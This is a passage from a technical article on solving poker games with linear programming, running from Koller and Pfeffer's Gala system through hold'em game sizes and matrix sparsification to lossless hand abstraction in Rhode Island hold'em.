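The other lines support these three. One command writes the mark on a stored copy of the board, which the next "choose" uses to find the empty squares. Another makes the players alternate until someone wins or the board is full. The user sets the board size as a parameter when running the game, so one description covers a family of games.

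Gala can describe three-card poker using only "choose", "reveal" and "outcome" statements. A "choose" by nature deals the cards, with equal probabilities unless the description gives others, and a "reveal" shows each player their own card. Every bet or pass is a "choose" followed by a "reveal" to the opponent, and "outcome" pays the winner. For real poker hands, Gala has ready-made tools that group cards by rank and find the size of each group. For example, two nines and three sixes give the sizes 3 and 2, which a short table lists as a full house.

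### Building the tree

Gala's interpreter builds the tree by running through every possible course of the game. At each "choose" it adds a node and explores the branches one after another. At each "outcome" it adds a leaf and goes back to the most recent node with an unexplored branch.

The interpreter assigns each new node to an information set based on the facts revealed to the player so far, the choices now available, and all of the player's own past decisions. Nodes that match on all three go into the same set. The available choices matter because a player with different legal moves at two nodes can tell them apart.

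On the ordinary nine-square board, the first player has 18 opening moves, since each square can take either mark. The second player sees which square was taken but not the mark, so the 18 resulting nodes form nine information sets, each containing one node for x and one for o. The second player then has 16 moves at each node, which makes 288 nodes for the third turn. The first player remembers their own move and knows the opponent's square but not the opponent's mark, so these nodes form 144 information sets of two nodes each.

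Suppose that, by the fourth turn, the second player has written an x in the same line as the first player's two squares. The two hidden marks could be any of four combinations, but two x's would have completed the line and ended the game. The interpreter has already put a leaf there, so it needs no special rule to leave only three nodes in the information set.

Facts and decisions accumulate and never disappear, so the resulting trees have the perfect recall that the sequence form requires.

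### Solving the game and reading the answer

For a two-player zero-sum game, Gala converts the tree into the sequence form, writes out the linear program derived above and passes it to CPLEX, a commercial optimisation library. For other games it calls GAMBIT, a game-theory toolkit by Richard McKelvey and Ted Turocy. GAMBIT's algorithms used the normal form, so in 1995 Gala could describe games with many players but solve only very small ones.

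The last part of Gala uses the solver's output to list the recommended probability of each move at any decision point. It can also give the expected value of a branch and a player's beliefs about what the opponent holds. For example, when player 2 holds the queen in three-card poker and faces a bet, there is a one-in-four chance that the bet is a bluff. Koller and Pfeffer intended this display for researchers, teachers and people who wanted help with a decision. Gala can also play the game by following the computed strategy.

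### The running times of 1995

The sequence form is exponentially smaller than the normal form in theory, and Koller and Pfeffer tested what difference this made in practice. They used Gala to generate a series of game trees. GAMBIT converted each tree to the normal form, and Gala converted it to the sequence form. CPLEX solved the linear programs in both cases, so the comparison did not depend on the choice of solver.

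Koller and Pfeffer used two games: Kuhn's poker with increasingly large decks, and an inspection game, which game theorists had studied as a model of on-site inspections under arms control treaties. In such games, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over time, and the other side chooses when to risk a violation.

The plots comparing the two methods cover trees of up to about 3,000 nodes, and the curves have the expected exponential and polynomial shapes. Koller and Pfeffer could not obtain normal-form results for the larger games. They do not give the exact size at which the conversion failed, but for poker it must have been small. With six cards, the tree has 271 nodes and the matrix has about 3 million entries, or 24 megabytes at eight bytes each. With eight cards, the tree has 505 nodes and the matrix needs 3.4 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary workstation had in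 1995.

The sequence-form runs continued to about 25,000 nodes, roughly the size of Kuhn's game with a deck of 52 different ranks (23,869 nodes). The biggest poker games took less than 160 seconds in total. Gala spent most of that time generating the linear program, which CPLEX then solved in less than 10 seconds. Koller and Pfeffer concluded that a better generator would make the system considerably faster, and that the running time in practice was a small polynomial in the size of the tree.

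The inspection game took much longer to solve. Its plot covers the same range of tree sizes, but the time axis extends to 2,500 seconds instead of 160. The number of nodes therefore does not predict solving time well when games differ in structure. The conference paper left the explanation to a longer version. Part of the reason may be that poker trees reduce to unusually small payoff matrices. In the 52-card game, each information set contains 51 nodes, one for each card the opponent may hold, so the matrix has far fewer rows and columns than the tree has nodes.

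### Bluffing with eight cards

Koller and Pfeffer also looked at the strategies themselves and printed those for a deck of eight cards, numbered 1 to 8. At the opening, player 1 bets fairly often with the 1, somewhat less often with the 2, never with the middle cards, and often with the high cards. If player 1 passes, player 2 bets with very high probability when holding a low card.

The game is small enough to check by hand. It has many optimal strategies, and this is one pair of them:

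| Card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the opening | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Player 1 calls after passing | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 bets after a pass | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 calls a bet | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gala's solution divides player 1's bluffs differently between the 1 and the 2. The division hardly matters, as long as the betting probabilities for the 1 and the 2 add up to 3/4 and those for the 6, 7 and 8 add up to 9/4. One bet in four is then a bluff, as in the three-card game.

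It makes sense to bluff with the worst cards rather than middling ones, because a middling card can win when neither player bets. A middling card has little advantage if player 2 calls, because player 2 calls mostly with good cards, which beat it too. Against player 2's strategy in the table, player 1 loses an average of $1 with the 1, whether player 1 bets or passes and then folds. The same is true of the 2, because it beats only the 1, and player 2 always bets the 1 after a pass. With the 3, betting loses 86 cents on average and passing loses only 76, because sometimes both players pass and the 3 wins. With the 4, betting loses 67 cents and passing loses 48.

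The same reasoning applies to player 2, who can never win a showdown with the 1. Koller and Pfeffer suggested a psychological explanation, that player 2 bets low cards to discourage player 1 from betting in the last round. They added that other seemingly human behaviour, such as underbidding, is also optimal in more complex games.

The pattern also holds outside the eight-card game. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy solved a game with the same betting in which each hand is a random number between 0 and 1. In their solution, when the bet equals the ante, player 1 bets with the lowest ninth of hands and the highest third, so one bet in four is again a bluff. After a pass, player 2 bets with the lowest sixth and the highest half.

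The eight-card game is worth 1/16 of a dollar per hand to player 2. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, ran Gala on the game about a decade later and got the same value, 0.0625 coins. They then tested Gala's strategies by computing the best reply to each. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, it determines the player's beliefs about the opponent's card at each information set, so a program can find the best reply by working backwards from the end of the game. The best reply to player 1's strategy won 0.0625 coins per game, and the best reply to player 2's strategy lost 0.0625. Neither reply did better than the value of the game, so both of Gala's strategies had an exploitability of zero.

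### Optimal strategies that return gifts

Some of the strategies Gala computed were harder to justify, because an optimal strategy can fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. Koller and Pfeffer gave an example in a longer 1997 article on the system, *Representations and solutions for game-theoretic problems*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) quote it in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*. Player 1 is sure of winning $1 against a perfect opponent. If the opponent blunders and player 1 could now win $10,000 at once, a player following an optimal strategy may still carry on and collect the $1.

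In their work on sequential equilibria, Miltersen and Sørensen produced the same behaviour in a game they called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a full deck. Player 1 can either end the game with no money changing hands or offer player 2 $1,000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2 should answer "no", which is right 51 times in 52. GAMBIT, running the algorithm that Gala uses, returned a strategy in which player 2 always answers "yes". This strategy is still optimal, because a sensible player 1 never makes the offer.

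A similar fault appeared in three-card poker when Koller and Pfeffer let a player raise after a bet. Player 1 passed with the highest card, player 2 bet, and player 1 then only called, although the hand could not lose. A raise would gain nothing against a perfect opponent, who would never call it, but it could win another dollar from a person who did. This is a weakness in a program that plays against people, and low exploitability does not rule it out.

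### How far the method could go

In 1995 Koller and Pfeffer expected to solve games with hundreds of thousands of nodes in the near future, and they came close in their 1997 article. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, credit that article with solving poker games of up to 140,000 nodes and put the practical limit of the approach at about a million nodes.

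One of the games that Gala could solve by then was a little closer to real poker. According to Pena (1999), Koller and Pfeffer used a deck of 11 cards and dealt five to each player. There are 2,772 ways to deal those hands. If the betting follows the same pattern as in Kuhn's game, the tree has 24,949 nodes.

In a passage that Pena quotes, Koller and Pfeffer estimated that the game tree for five-card draw, in which players may exchange some of their cards, has more than 10^25 nodes. They wrote that they were "nowhere close" to solving full-scale poker and thought it unlikely that they ever would. They compared poker with chess, where the algorithms are also efficient in the size of the tree but the tree is also far too big.

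The numbers supported them, since going from 140,000 nodes to 10^25 means doubling the size of the largest solvable game about 66 times. Even if computing power and memory had doubled every year and running time had grown only in proportion to the size of the tree, that would have taken until the 2060s. But this estimate assumes that a program has to work through the entire tree with a method like Gala's. Researchers later used a different algorithm to solve two-player limit hold'em, which has far fewer nodes than five-card draw.

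### The proposal to cluster the deals

Chess programs play well without solving chess, and in 1995 Koller and Pfeffer asked whether poker programs could do the same. The obvious approach, searching ahead from the current position, is difficult in poker because a player knows only the current information set, not the exact node. The opponent's information sets are also a problem, because they can extend beyond whatever part of the tree the program searches. For example, if a program examines only the deal in which player 1 has the queen and player 2 has the jack, it leaves out the deal in which player 1 has the king instead, even though player 2 cannot tell the two deals apart.

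Their other suggestion was to make the game smaller. They had noticed that in the solutions to small poker games, a player often plays many different hands the same way. A program could therefore group the possible deals into clusters, treat all the deals in a cluster alike, and solve the resulting game completely. Researchers later called this method abstraction and the clusters buckets.

The table for eight cards shows the regularity they had in mind. Both players treat the 3 and 4 alike at every decision, and likewise the 6, 7 and 8. Five buckets are therefore enough for both strategies: 1, 2, 3–4, 5 and 6–8. Each player then has 21 sequences instead of 33, and both can still play an optimal strategy for the full game. The reduction is greater with larger decks. The game that Ferguson and colleagues solved has infinitely many hands, but six boundaries between ranges of hands describe both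 players' optimal strategies.

Koller and Pfeffer took their results to indicate that strategies computed this way "would be very close to optimal". But they had not yet tried the approach, and their evidence came from much simpler games than those they hoped to apply it to. In one-card poker, the cards have a fixed order of strength, so similar hands are easy to identify. In Texas hold'em, a weak hand can become strong when the next shared card appears, and two hands that are equally good now may have very different prospects.

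A program must also choose its buckets before it knows the solution, while the five buckets above came from the solution. Small errors in the grouping can matter. In every optimal strategy for player 2, the player always bets the 1 after a pass but bets the 2 only one time in six. A program that put these two cards into one bucket could therefore not find an optimal strategy for player 2, even though grouping the two lowest cards seems natural.

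Other researchers soon tried the idea on poker. *Towards Approximately Optimal Poker* describes early experiments aimed at Texas hold'em, starting with games that have a single round of betting. The method ranked all possible hands by strength and grouped them, so the solver had fewer distinct hands to process.

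## Limit Texas hold'em: why the linear program becomes too large

Grouping hands into buckets doesn't guarantee an optimal strategy, so it only makes sense if the full game is too large to solve. In two-player limit hold'em, a player never has more than three options at a time, and by Koller and Pfeffer's theorem a single linear program solves the game. But that program has nearly 6 × 10^14 variables, and its payoff matrix would take up about 8 exabytes (8 billion gigabytes).

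### Counting the game

One player can hold 1,326 hands, which leaves 1,225 possible hands for the other. There are then 17,296 possible flops, 45 turn cards and 44 river cards. Multiplying these gives about 5.6 × 10^13 complete deals.

The betting multiplies this number. After the flop, a round of betting can lead to the next stage in nine ways. Either both players check, or one player makes the first bet and someone calls after a total of one, two, three or four bets. Before the flop there are only seven ways, because the big blind already counts as the first bet. So 7 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 5,103 betting sequences lead to a showdown. Another 5,103 end with a fold, for a total of about 10^4.

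| Round | Deals so far | Points in the betting where a player must act | Decision nodes | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1.6 × 10^6 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^4 |
| Flop | 2.8 × 10^10 | 70 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^9 |
| Turn | 1.3 × 10^12 | 630 | 8.0 × 10^14 | 7.7 × 10^11 |
| River | 5.6 × 10^13 | 5,670 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^14 |

The tree has about 8.5 × 10^17 nodes, including leaves, and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Nearly all the information sets are on the river, where each contains 990 nodes, one for every hand the opponent may hold.

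No-limit hold'em is far larger. The Annual Computer Poker Competition later used a version with blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000, which has more than 10^161 information sets. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no computer could store even one number for each information set.

### Storing the payoff matrix

In limit hold'em each player has about 4 × 10^14 sequences, so the payoff matrix of the sequence form has about that many rows and columns. Most pairs of sequences cannot occur together, for example because they involve different shared cards, and a program can leave out their entries. But almost every leaf has its own entry, as in three-card poker. This leaves about 5 × 10^17 nonzero entries, since only showdowns that end in a tie pay nothing.

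Each payoff normally takes eight bytes to store, and recording its column takes about another eight because there are so many columns. The total is 8 × 10^18 bytes, the combined memory of 500 million computers with 16 gigabytes each. Merging hands that differ only in their suits reduces the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10^13 without losing anything, but the matrix would still take several hundred petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

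Storing the strategies, with one number for every sequence of both players, takes less than 7 petabytes even before any merging. The matrix takes over a thousand times as much because it has an entry for each *pair* of hands that can meet, rather than for each hand separately.

### Polynomial in the tree, exponential in the rules

The linear program grows only in proportion to the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of the game. As the table above shows, the turn and the river each multiply the number of decision nodes by about 400, though each adds only a sentence or two to the rules. A sixth shared card with its own round of betting would multiply the number by nearly 400 again.

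Similarly, in no-limit hold'em, raising the stacks from $1,000 to $20,000 adds only one digit to the rules but allows many more bet sizes at almost every decision. If the blinds stay the same, the number of possible betting sequences grows faster than any fixed power of the stack size.

Koller and Pfeffer's method is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the size of the tree, including for limit hold'em, but polynomial running times can differ greatly. On a processor that performs a billion basic operations per second, a polynomial algorithm that needs one operation per node would finish in 27 years, or in about two days if 4,800 such processors could share the work perfectly. Another polynomial algorithm, which needs a number of operations equal to the square of the number of nodes, would take about 2 × 10^19 years on one processor.

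### What happens inside a solver

An LP solver needs memory for its own calculations as well as for the program. The simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner of the region that satisfies the constraints. At each corner it uses a *basis*, a square matrix with as many columns as there are constraints, and solves systems of equations with it to find the next corner. Solvers usually factor the basis into two triangular matrices, because triangular systems can be solved one variable at a time. These matrices often have nonzero entries where the basis had zeros. This *fill-in* takes extra memory, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of constraints.

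Running time is also a problem because it tends to grow at least with the square of the program's size. As a rule of thumb, simplex takes a few steps per constraint, and each step requires work on a large part of the matrix.

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the region and usually need only a few dozen steps. But each step takes a lot of computation, because the solver has to solve a system of equations with the matrix MDM', where M is the constraint matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that changes from step to step. Any two constraints that share a variable can produce a nonzero entry in MDM', so one variable that appears in 1,000 constraints can create a million entries. Poker has many such variables. For example, the weight that player 2 gives to calling with a particular hand on the river affects player 1's payoff from betting with almost every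 hand.

A solver's memory use can therefore grow faster than the linear program, which can itself grow faster than the number of sequences. Iterative algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoid both problems by storing a few numbers for each sequence and computing payoffs from the rules when needed. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) ran a version of CFR on 4,800 processors for 68 days to find a nearly optimal strategy for the full limit game.

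### Factoring the payoff matrix

*Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) looks for a way to make the linear program itself smaller. The payoff matrix of a poker game is large but repetitive, because a hand wins the same amount from every weaker hand in a showdown.

In the eight-card game, for example, suppose player 1 bets and player 2 calls. The payoff for player 1's 5 depends on how often player 2 calls with the 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all four have the same coefficient. The payoffs for the 6, 7 and 8 contain the same four terms, making 16 entries in the matrix. A new variable w can stand for the total weight of player 2's calls with the four low cards. Defining w takes four entries and using it takes four more, so eight entries replace 16. The same substitution can then be repeated separately within the low cards and within the high cards,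 and so on for smaller groups. With 1,024 hands, this reduces about 524,000 winning entries to about 10,000. In general, n hands need about n log n entries instead of n².

In matrix notation, the method replaces A with Â + UV', where U, V and the remainder Â together have far fewer nonzero entries than A. The linear program gains the equations w = U'x and uses w so that the product UV' never appears. If the factoring is exact, the optimal strategies do not change, because w is only shorthand for a sum.

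Finding the best factoring is hard, since even choosing the single column and row whose product cancels the most entries is NP-hard. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm instead starts with a guess for the column, finds the best row for it, improves the column, and repeats until nothing changes. It then subtracts the product and looks for the next pair.

They tested the method on *endgames* of no-limit hold'em, which begin when all five shared cards are on the table and only the last round of betting remains. The eight river endgames came from the 2017 match in which the program Libratus beat four professionals. Zhang and Sandholm allowed only a few bet sizes. Each endgame also needs assumed probabilities for the hands that the players hold when it begins, because in a game of hidden information the end of the tree cannot be solved separately from the rest. These are the results for four of the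 endgames, with Gurobi, a commercial solver, running on a single processor core:

| Endgame | Nonzero entries before and after factoring | Time to factor | Simplex, factored | Barrier, factored | Simplex, unfactored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 1 | 58.7 million → 0.74 million | 145 s | 364 s, 259 MB | 2,116 s, 1,645 MB | 2,904 s, 5,569 MB |
| River 3 | 60.8 million → 0.89 million | 181 s | 410 s, 272 MB | 1,584 s, 1,730 MB | unsolved after an hour |
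| River 6 | 27.9 million → 0.45 million | 71 s | 38 s, 164 MB | 516 s, 848 MB | 142 s, 2,292 MB |
| River 7 | 23.1 million → 0.45 million | 68 s | 21 s, 159 MB | 708 s, 770 MB | 81 s, 2,086 MB |

Factoring reduced the memory simplex needed by a factor of at least 13. It saved less time, and none on River 7 once the 68 seconds spent factoring are included. Without factoring, the barrier method ran out of time or memory on every endgame.

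The comparison with CFR depends on the accuracy required. On the river endgames, a fast poker-specific version of CFR came within a few ten-thousandths of a big blind of equilibrium, and simplex came more than a thousand times closer in the same total time. But Zhang and Sandholm estimated that the CFR program, which was tuned for endgames starting on the turn, could have run about 20 times faster on the river. In the one turn endgame they tried, CFR came somewhat closer to equilibrium than the barrier method, the faster of the two LP solvers there, and used less than a tenth of the memory. Simplex came about 40 times closer than CFR, but took 54 minutes.

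Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, made the factoring much faster by using poker's structure directly. The betting follows the same small tree for every pair of hands, so the whole matrix can be built from three small tables: the payoffs when somebody folds, the size of the pot at each showdown, and which hand beats which. With the hands sorted by strength, each row of the last table differs from the row above in only a few places, so it is enough to store the differences and keep a running total. In the eight-card game, for example, the total weight of the cards below the 6 is the total for the cards below the 5 plus the weight of the 5.

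This method took about a second or less, where the earlier one took minutes or hours, and it left 200 to 400 times fewer entries than the original matrix had. Farina and Sandholm used it to solve the same eight river endgames with all the bet sizes that Libratus had used. The largest had 479 million entries before factoring. One of the smaller ones, with 96 million, had exhausted their computer's 32 gigabytes of memory when they tried to solve it without factoring.

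Solving times also rose quickly with the size of the LP. The two smallest endgames had about 270,000 entries after factoring and took 7 and 27 seconds to solve. The three largest had about 1.6 million and took between 2 hours 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. About six times as many entries therefore required at least 300 times as much computing time.

Factoring would greatly reduce the storage needed for limit hold'em. Zhang and Sandholm's factored endgames had eight to ten nonzero entries for every sequence. If the same held for the full game, the matrix would shrink from 8 exabytes to about 120 petabytes, or to about 5 petabytes if equivalent hands were merged first. But it would still have 200 million times as many entries as the endgames that took Farina and Sandholm's solver more than two hours. Even if solving time grew only in proportion to the number of entries, the full game would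 take over 50,000 years on the same machine.

Linear programs remain useful for small parts of a game because they are precise. For example, methods that produce sensible play after an opponent's mistake need to start from an extremely accurate equilibrium. Solvers can also handle extra conditions. Farina and Sandholm required every move probability to be 0 or 1 and found strategies without randomisation that still guaranteed more than 98% of the value of each endgame. Such strategies can still be hard to predict because the deal is random. A player with hundreds of possible hands can always bluff with some weak hands and never with others, and an opponent who cannot see the cards has trouble telling this from bluffing at random.

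### The linear programming results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to two long-standing problems about linear programming. One is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains that mathematicians have known since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. But the bound on the number of arithmetic operations depended on how many digits the numbers in the program had, as well as on the numbers of variables and constraints. The new algorithm's bound doesn't depend on the number of digits.

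The main difficulty in poker is the number of entries in the matrix, not their length. For limit hold'em the matrix has 5 × 10^17 entries, and an algorithm that takes it as input has to read them all. With blinds of 1 and 2 units, multiplying every payoff by the number of complete deals turns the entries into whole numbers of at most 11 digits.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that some polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and faces of a many-dimensional solid limits the length of the shortest path along its edges between any two corners. Simplex moves along these edges, so it needs at least as many steps as there are edges on the shortest path to the best corner. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot have a polynomial worst-case running time.

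Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, while the linear program for limit hold'em has fewer than 10^15 variables. Solvers used in practice also shift the constraints slightly, among other tricks, so they don't follow the edges exactly. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with such shifts.

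*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games, in which chance affects what happens after each move. The algorithm covers only games of perfect information, so it does not apply to poker.

### Three players

With a third player at the table, the problem is no longer a linear program, however small the game. Let x, y and z be the realisation weights of the three players. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of

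x(i) × y(j) × z(k) × u(i, j, k)

over all combinations of sequences, where u is the payoff weighted by the probability of the chance moves. In a two-player game, player 1's possible payoffs are linear in the opponent's weights, and this allowed a single linear program to find the best reply and the opponent's strategy together. With three players, they contain products of two unknowns, y(j) × z(k).

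Finding an equilibrium for three players is hard even when their winnings add up to zero. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and pays or receives the difference. The three-player problem is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium for two players whose interests are only partly opposed. Both problems are PPAD-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for either would also solve a large class of problems for which no such algorithm is known. An equilibrium is also less useful to a player in a three-player game, because it no longer guarantees a fixed payoff if the other two change their strategies.

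In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tried to solve the equations exactly for three-player Kuhn poker. This game uses a four-card deck and otherwise resembles the two-player version, with one bet allowed per hand. The solver Gurobi handles the products of variables by splitting the variables' ranges into smaller and smaller pieces. Within each piece, it replaces the products with linear bounds, and it discards any piece that cannot contain a solution.

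The method worked quickly only after Ganzfried had removed obviously bad moves, such as folding the ace to a bet. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) improved the method by limiting the variables' ranges at the start. Some variables measure how much a player would lose by being forced to make a particular sequence of moves. The earlier program set no upper limit on them, but the loss can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, which is 6 chips. Similar reasoning limits the variables for the values of information sets.

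| Three-player Kuhn poker | Nodes | Exact method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cards, bad moves removed | 415 | without limits | 2.47 s |
| Four cards, full game | 601 | without limits | unsolved after 24 hours |
| Four cards, full game | 601 | with limits | 0.64 to 16.3 s |
| Five cards, full game | 1,501 | improved version | unsolved after 8 hours |

The times in the third row come from one run at each of eight choices of limits. The tightest limits were not the fastest, so it is hard to predict how the method would behave on other games. Ganzfried (2026) reports the failure with five cards in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. For comparison, Koller and Pfeffer solved two-player games of about 25,000 nodes in under three minutes in 1995.

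For larger games with three or more players, the remaining options are mostly approximate. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes a method that follows a smooth path through the possible realisation weights towards an equilibrium, but leaves large games to future work. CFR can run with three players but no longer guarantees an equilibrium. In Ganzfried's five-card game, it did very well for several hundred rounds and then got worse. The best results came from first running 1,000 rounds of *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly replies to the average of the others' past strategies. A second algorithm then adjusted the strategies in small steps to reduce what players could gain by changing them, until no player could gain more than 0.0001 chips per hand. This second algorithm needs the sequence form in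 memory, and Ganzfried notes that three-player Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two rounds of betting, is already too large for that.

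## Rhode Island hold'em: merging equivalent hands without loss

Factoring shrinks the linear program without changing the game. In 1995, Koller and Pfeffer suggested the alternative of solving a smaller game that treats some hands as the same. Jiefu Shi and Michael Littman tried this on poker a few years later and designed Rhode Island hold'em to test it. Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm then solved that game exactly by merging only interchangeable hands.

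Rhode Island hold'em keeps the structure of Texas hold'em but deals fewer cards. Each player antes $5 and receives one private card from a full deck of 52. The dealer turns up one shared card after the first round of betting and another after the second, and then a third round follows. If neither player has folded, each combines their private card with the two shared cards, and the better three-card hand wins. Bets and raises are $10 in the first round and $20 in the other two, and each round allows at most three of them. The game tree has more than 3.1 billion nodes, about 22,000 times as many as the largest poker games that Koller and Pfeffer solved.

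### Grouping hands by rank

Shi and Littman began with a simpler game with 200 possible hands and one round of betting. In *Towards Approximately Optimal Poker*, they grouped the hands into bins by strength and solved a smaller game in which chance deals each player a bin and the higher bin wins. They then computed the first player's optimal strategy for the full game and played it against second-player strategies based on 4 to 200 bins. Over 100,000 deals, a strategy with about 20 bins did almost as well as the optimal one.

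The match against a fixed optimal strategy was a fairly easy test, because an optimal opponent does not punish a player who bluffs with the right hands at the wrong frequency. An opponent who knew how the bins were made might have won more, but the match cannot measure how much more.

Ranking is also harder when there are several betting rounds, because players have to bet on incomplete hands. Suppose the first shared card in Rhode Island hold'em is the jack of hearts. A ranking by current strength puts a player with the ace of clubs above a player with the queen of hearts, but it does not account for each hand's chance of improving. Only 6 of the 50 cards the first player cannot see would improve the ace, each by making a pair. For the queen, 23 cards would help, and 17 of them would make a straight, a flush or both.

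Shi and Littman therefore ranked incomplete hands by the average value of the complete hands they could become. They played the bins against each other to estimate the payoffs of the smaller game. They also grouped the cards still to come, so that a player might know only that the next card would be a low diamond. A small number of bins again did well in a game with a full deck and three-card hands. Shi and Littman (2001) reported encouraging results on several medium-sized variants in *Abstraction Methods for Game Theoretic Poker*. But ranking by average can put a hand that will probably stay mediocre in the same bin as one that will become either very good or worthless, and the method does not guarantee a strategy that is close to optimal.

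### Finding interchangeable hands

A program can merge some hands without loss. Before the first bet in Rhode Island hold'em, it makes no difference which of the four kings a player holds, because the rules treat all suits alike. Once a heart appears among the shared cards, the king of hearts is worth more than the other three, which remain equivalent. A program that merges hands must therefore track how later cards can change their values.

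Gilpin and Sandholm's *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* presented a program called GameShrink that finds such equivalences from the rules, without any knowledge of poker. It applies to *games with ordered signals*, where a signal is a card or anything else that chance reveals. In each round, chance reveals a fixed number of private and public signals, and the players then make moves that everyone can see. The legal moves do not depend on the signals, and at the end the same ranking of hands applies to all players and determines who has won. Five-card draw is not such a game because the players decide how many cards to exchange.

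Since the betting has the same form whatever the cards are, GameShrink can ignore it while comparing hands. It works on the *signal tree*, which contains only the deals. Dealing the four cards of Rhode Island hold'em one at a time gives a signal tree of

1 + 52 + 52 × 51 + 52 × 51 × 50 + 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 = 6,632,705 nodes,

compared with billions in the game tree. In general, if each of r rounds of betting can end in b ways without a fold, the signal tree has at most 1/b^r as many nodes as the game tree. In Rhode Island hold'em, b is 7 and r is 3, so the limit is 1/343, or about 0.3%.

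The test for merging is recursive. Two nodes at the same level of the signal tree are *ordered game isomorphic* if either of these conditions holds:

- Both are leaves, and the payoffs are the same for every way in which the betting can end.
- Neither is a leaf, and their children can be paired off so that the two nodes in each pair are equally likely and are themselves ordered game isomorphic.

A program can apply this definition from the bottom up, comparing the leaves first and then using the results to compare their parents. At each step it checks whether a complete pairing of the children exists, which is a standard matching problem with fast algorithms. The running time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes in the signal tree.

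GameShrink merges isomorphic nodes only if they have the same parent. Two hands that the player could tell apart in an earlier round therefore stay separate. The smaller game keeps perfect recall, so the sequence form still applies.

### Two jacks and two kings

Gilpin and Sandholm illustrate the method with a deck of four cards, two jacks and two kings. Each player receives one card, and the betting tree below each deal has nine nodes, as in Kuhn's poker. If the cards are dealt one at a time, the root has four children, one for each card player 1 may receive. Each of these has three children for player 2's card, which makes twelve deals. The whole tree has 1 + 4 + 12 × 9 = 113 nodes.

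Suppose that the suits are spades and hearts, and compare the two jacks as cards for player 1. Their children are player 2's possible cards:

| Player 1 holds | Player 2 holds | Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| jack of spades | jack of hearts | tie |
| jack of spades | king of spades | player 2 wins |
| jack of spades | king of hearts | player 2 wins |
| jack of hearts | jack of spades | tie |
| jack of hearts | king of spades | player 2 wins |
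| jack of hearts | king of hearts | player 2 wins |

Each line in the top half matches a line in the bottom half with the same probability and payoffs, so the jacks are isomorphic. A jack and a king are not isomorphic, because the jack's two losing deals have no match: a player with a king never loses a showdown.

Once both players treat the jacks as one card, seven deals remain and the tree has 1 + 3 + 7 × 9 = 67 nodes. Merging the kings as well leaves four deals and 1 + 2 + 4 × 9 = 39 nodes. The probabilities must reflect the merged cards, so a player with a jack faces the other jack with probability 1/3 and a king with probability 2/3. Each player has 9 sequences instead of 17.

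### Why an equilibrium of the smaller game still works

Gilpin and Sandholm proved that any Nash equilibrium of the merged game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original one. To play it in the original game, a player treats every hand in a merged group the same way. The theorem holds for any number of players, although with three or more the smaller game may still be very hard to solve.

To see why, suppose player 2 follows a strategy from the merged game, and so plays both jacks alike and both kings alike. For every deal that gives player 1 the king of spades, there is an equally likely deal that gives player 1 the king of hearts, with the same payoffs and the same behaviour from player 2. Any plan therefore earns the same with either king, and a plan that is best for one is best for both, so player 1 gains nothing by telling the kings apart. If player 1 could not gain by changing strategy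 in the merged game, the same is true in the original. The same argument applies to player 2.

Merging loses nothing for someone who needs only one optimal strategy, but the original game can have other equilibria that the merged game cannot express. In the four-card game, the merged solution has value 0 and neither player ever bluffs. Player 1 bets a king at most half the time. If player 1 bet kings more often, a pass would suggest a weak hand, and player 2 could profit by bluffing with a jack. In the original game, player 1 can also always bet the king of spades and never bet the king of hearts. This works just as well because an opponent with a jack doesn't know which king to expect, but the merged game cannot express it because it treats both kings alike.

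### Solving Rhode Island hold'em

The size of the linear program for the original game follows from the rules. A player can see 52 different cards in the first round, 52 × 51 combinations of cards in the second and 52 × 51 × 50 in the third. A round of betting can lead to the next in seven ways, so the number of situations in which a player can begin a round is

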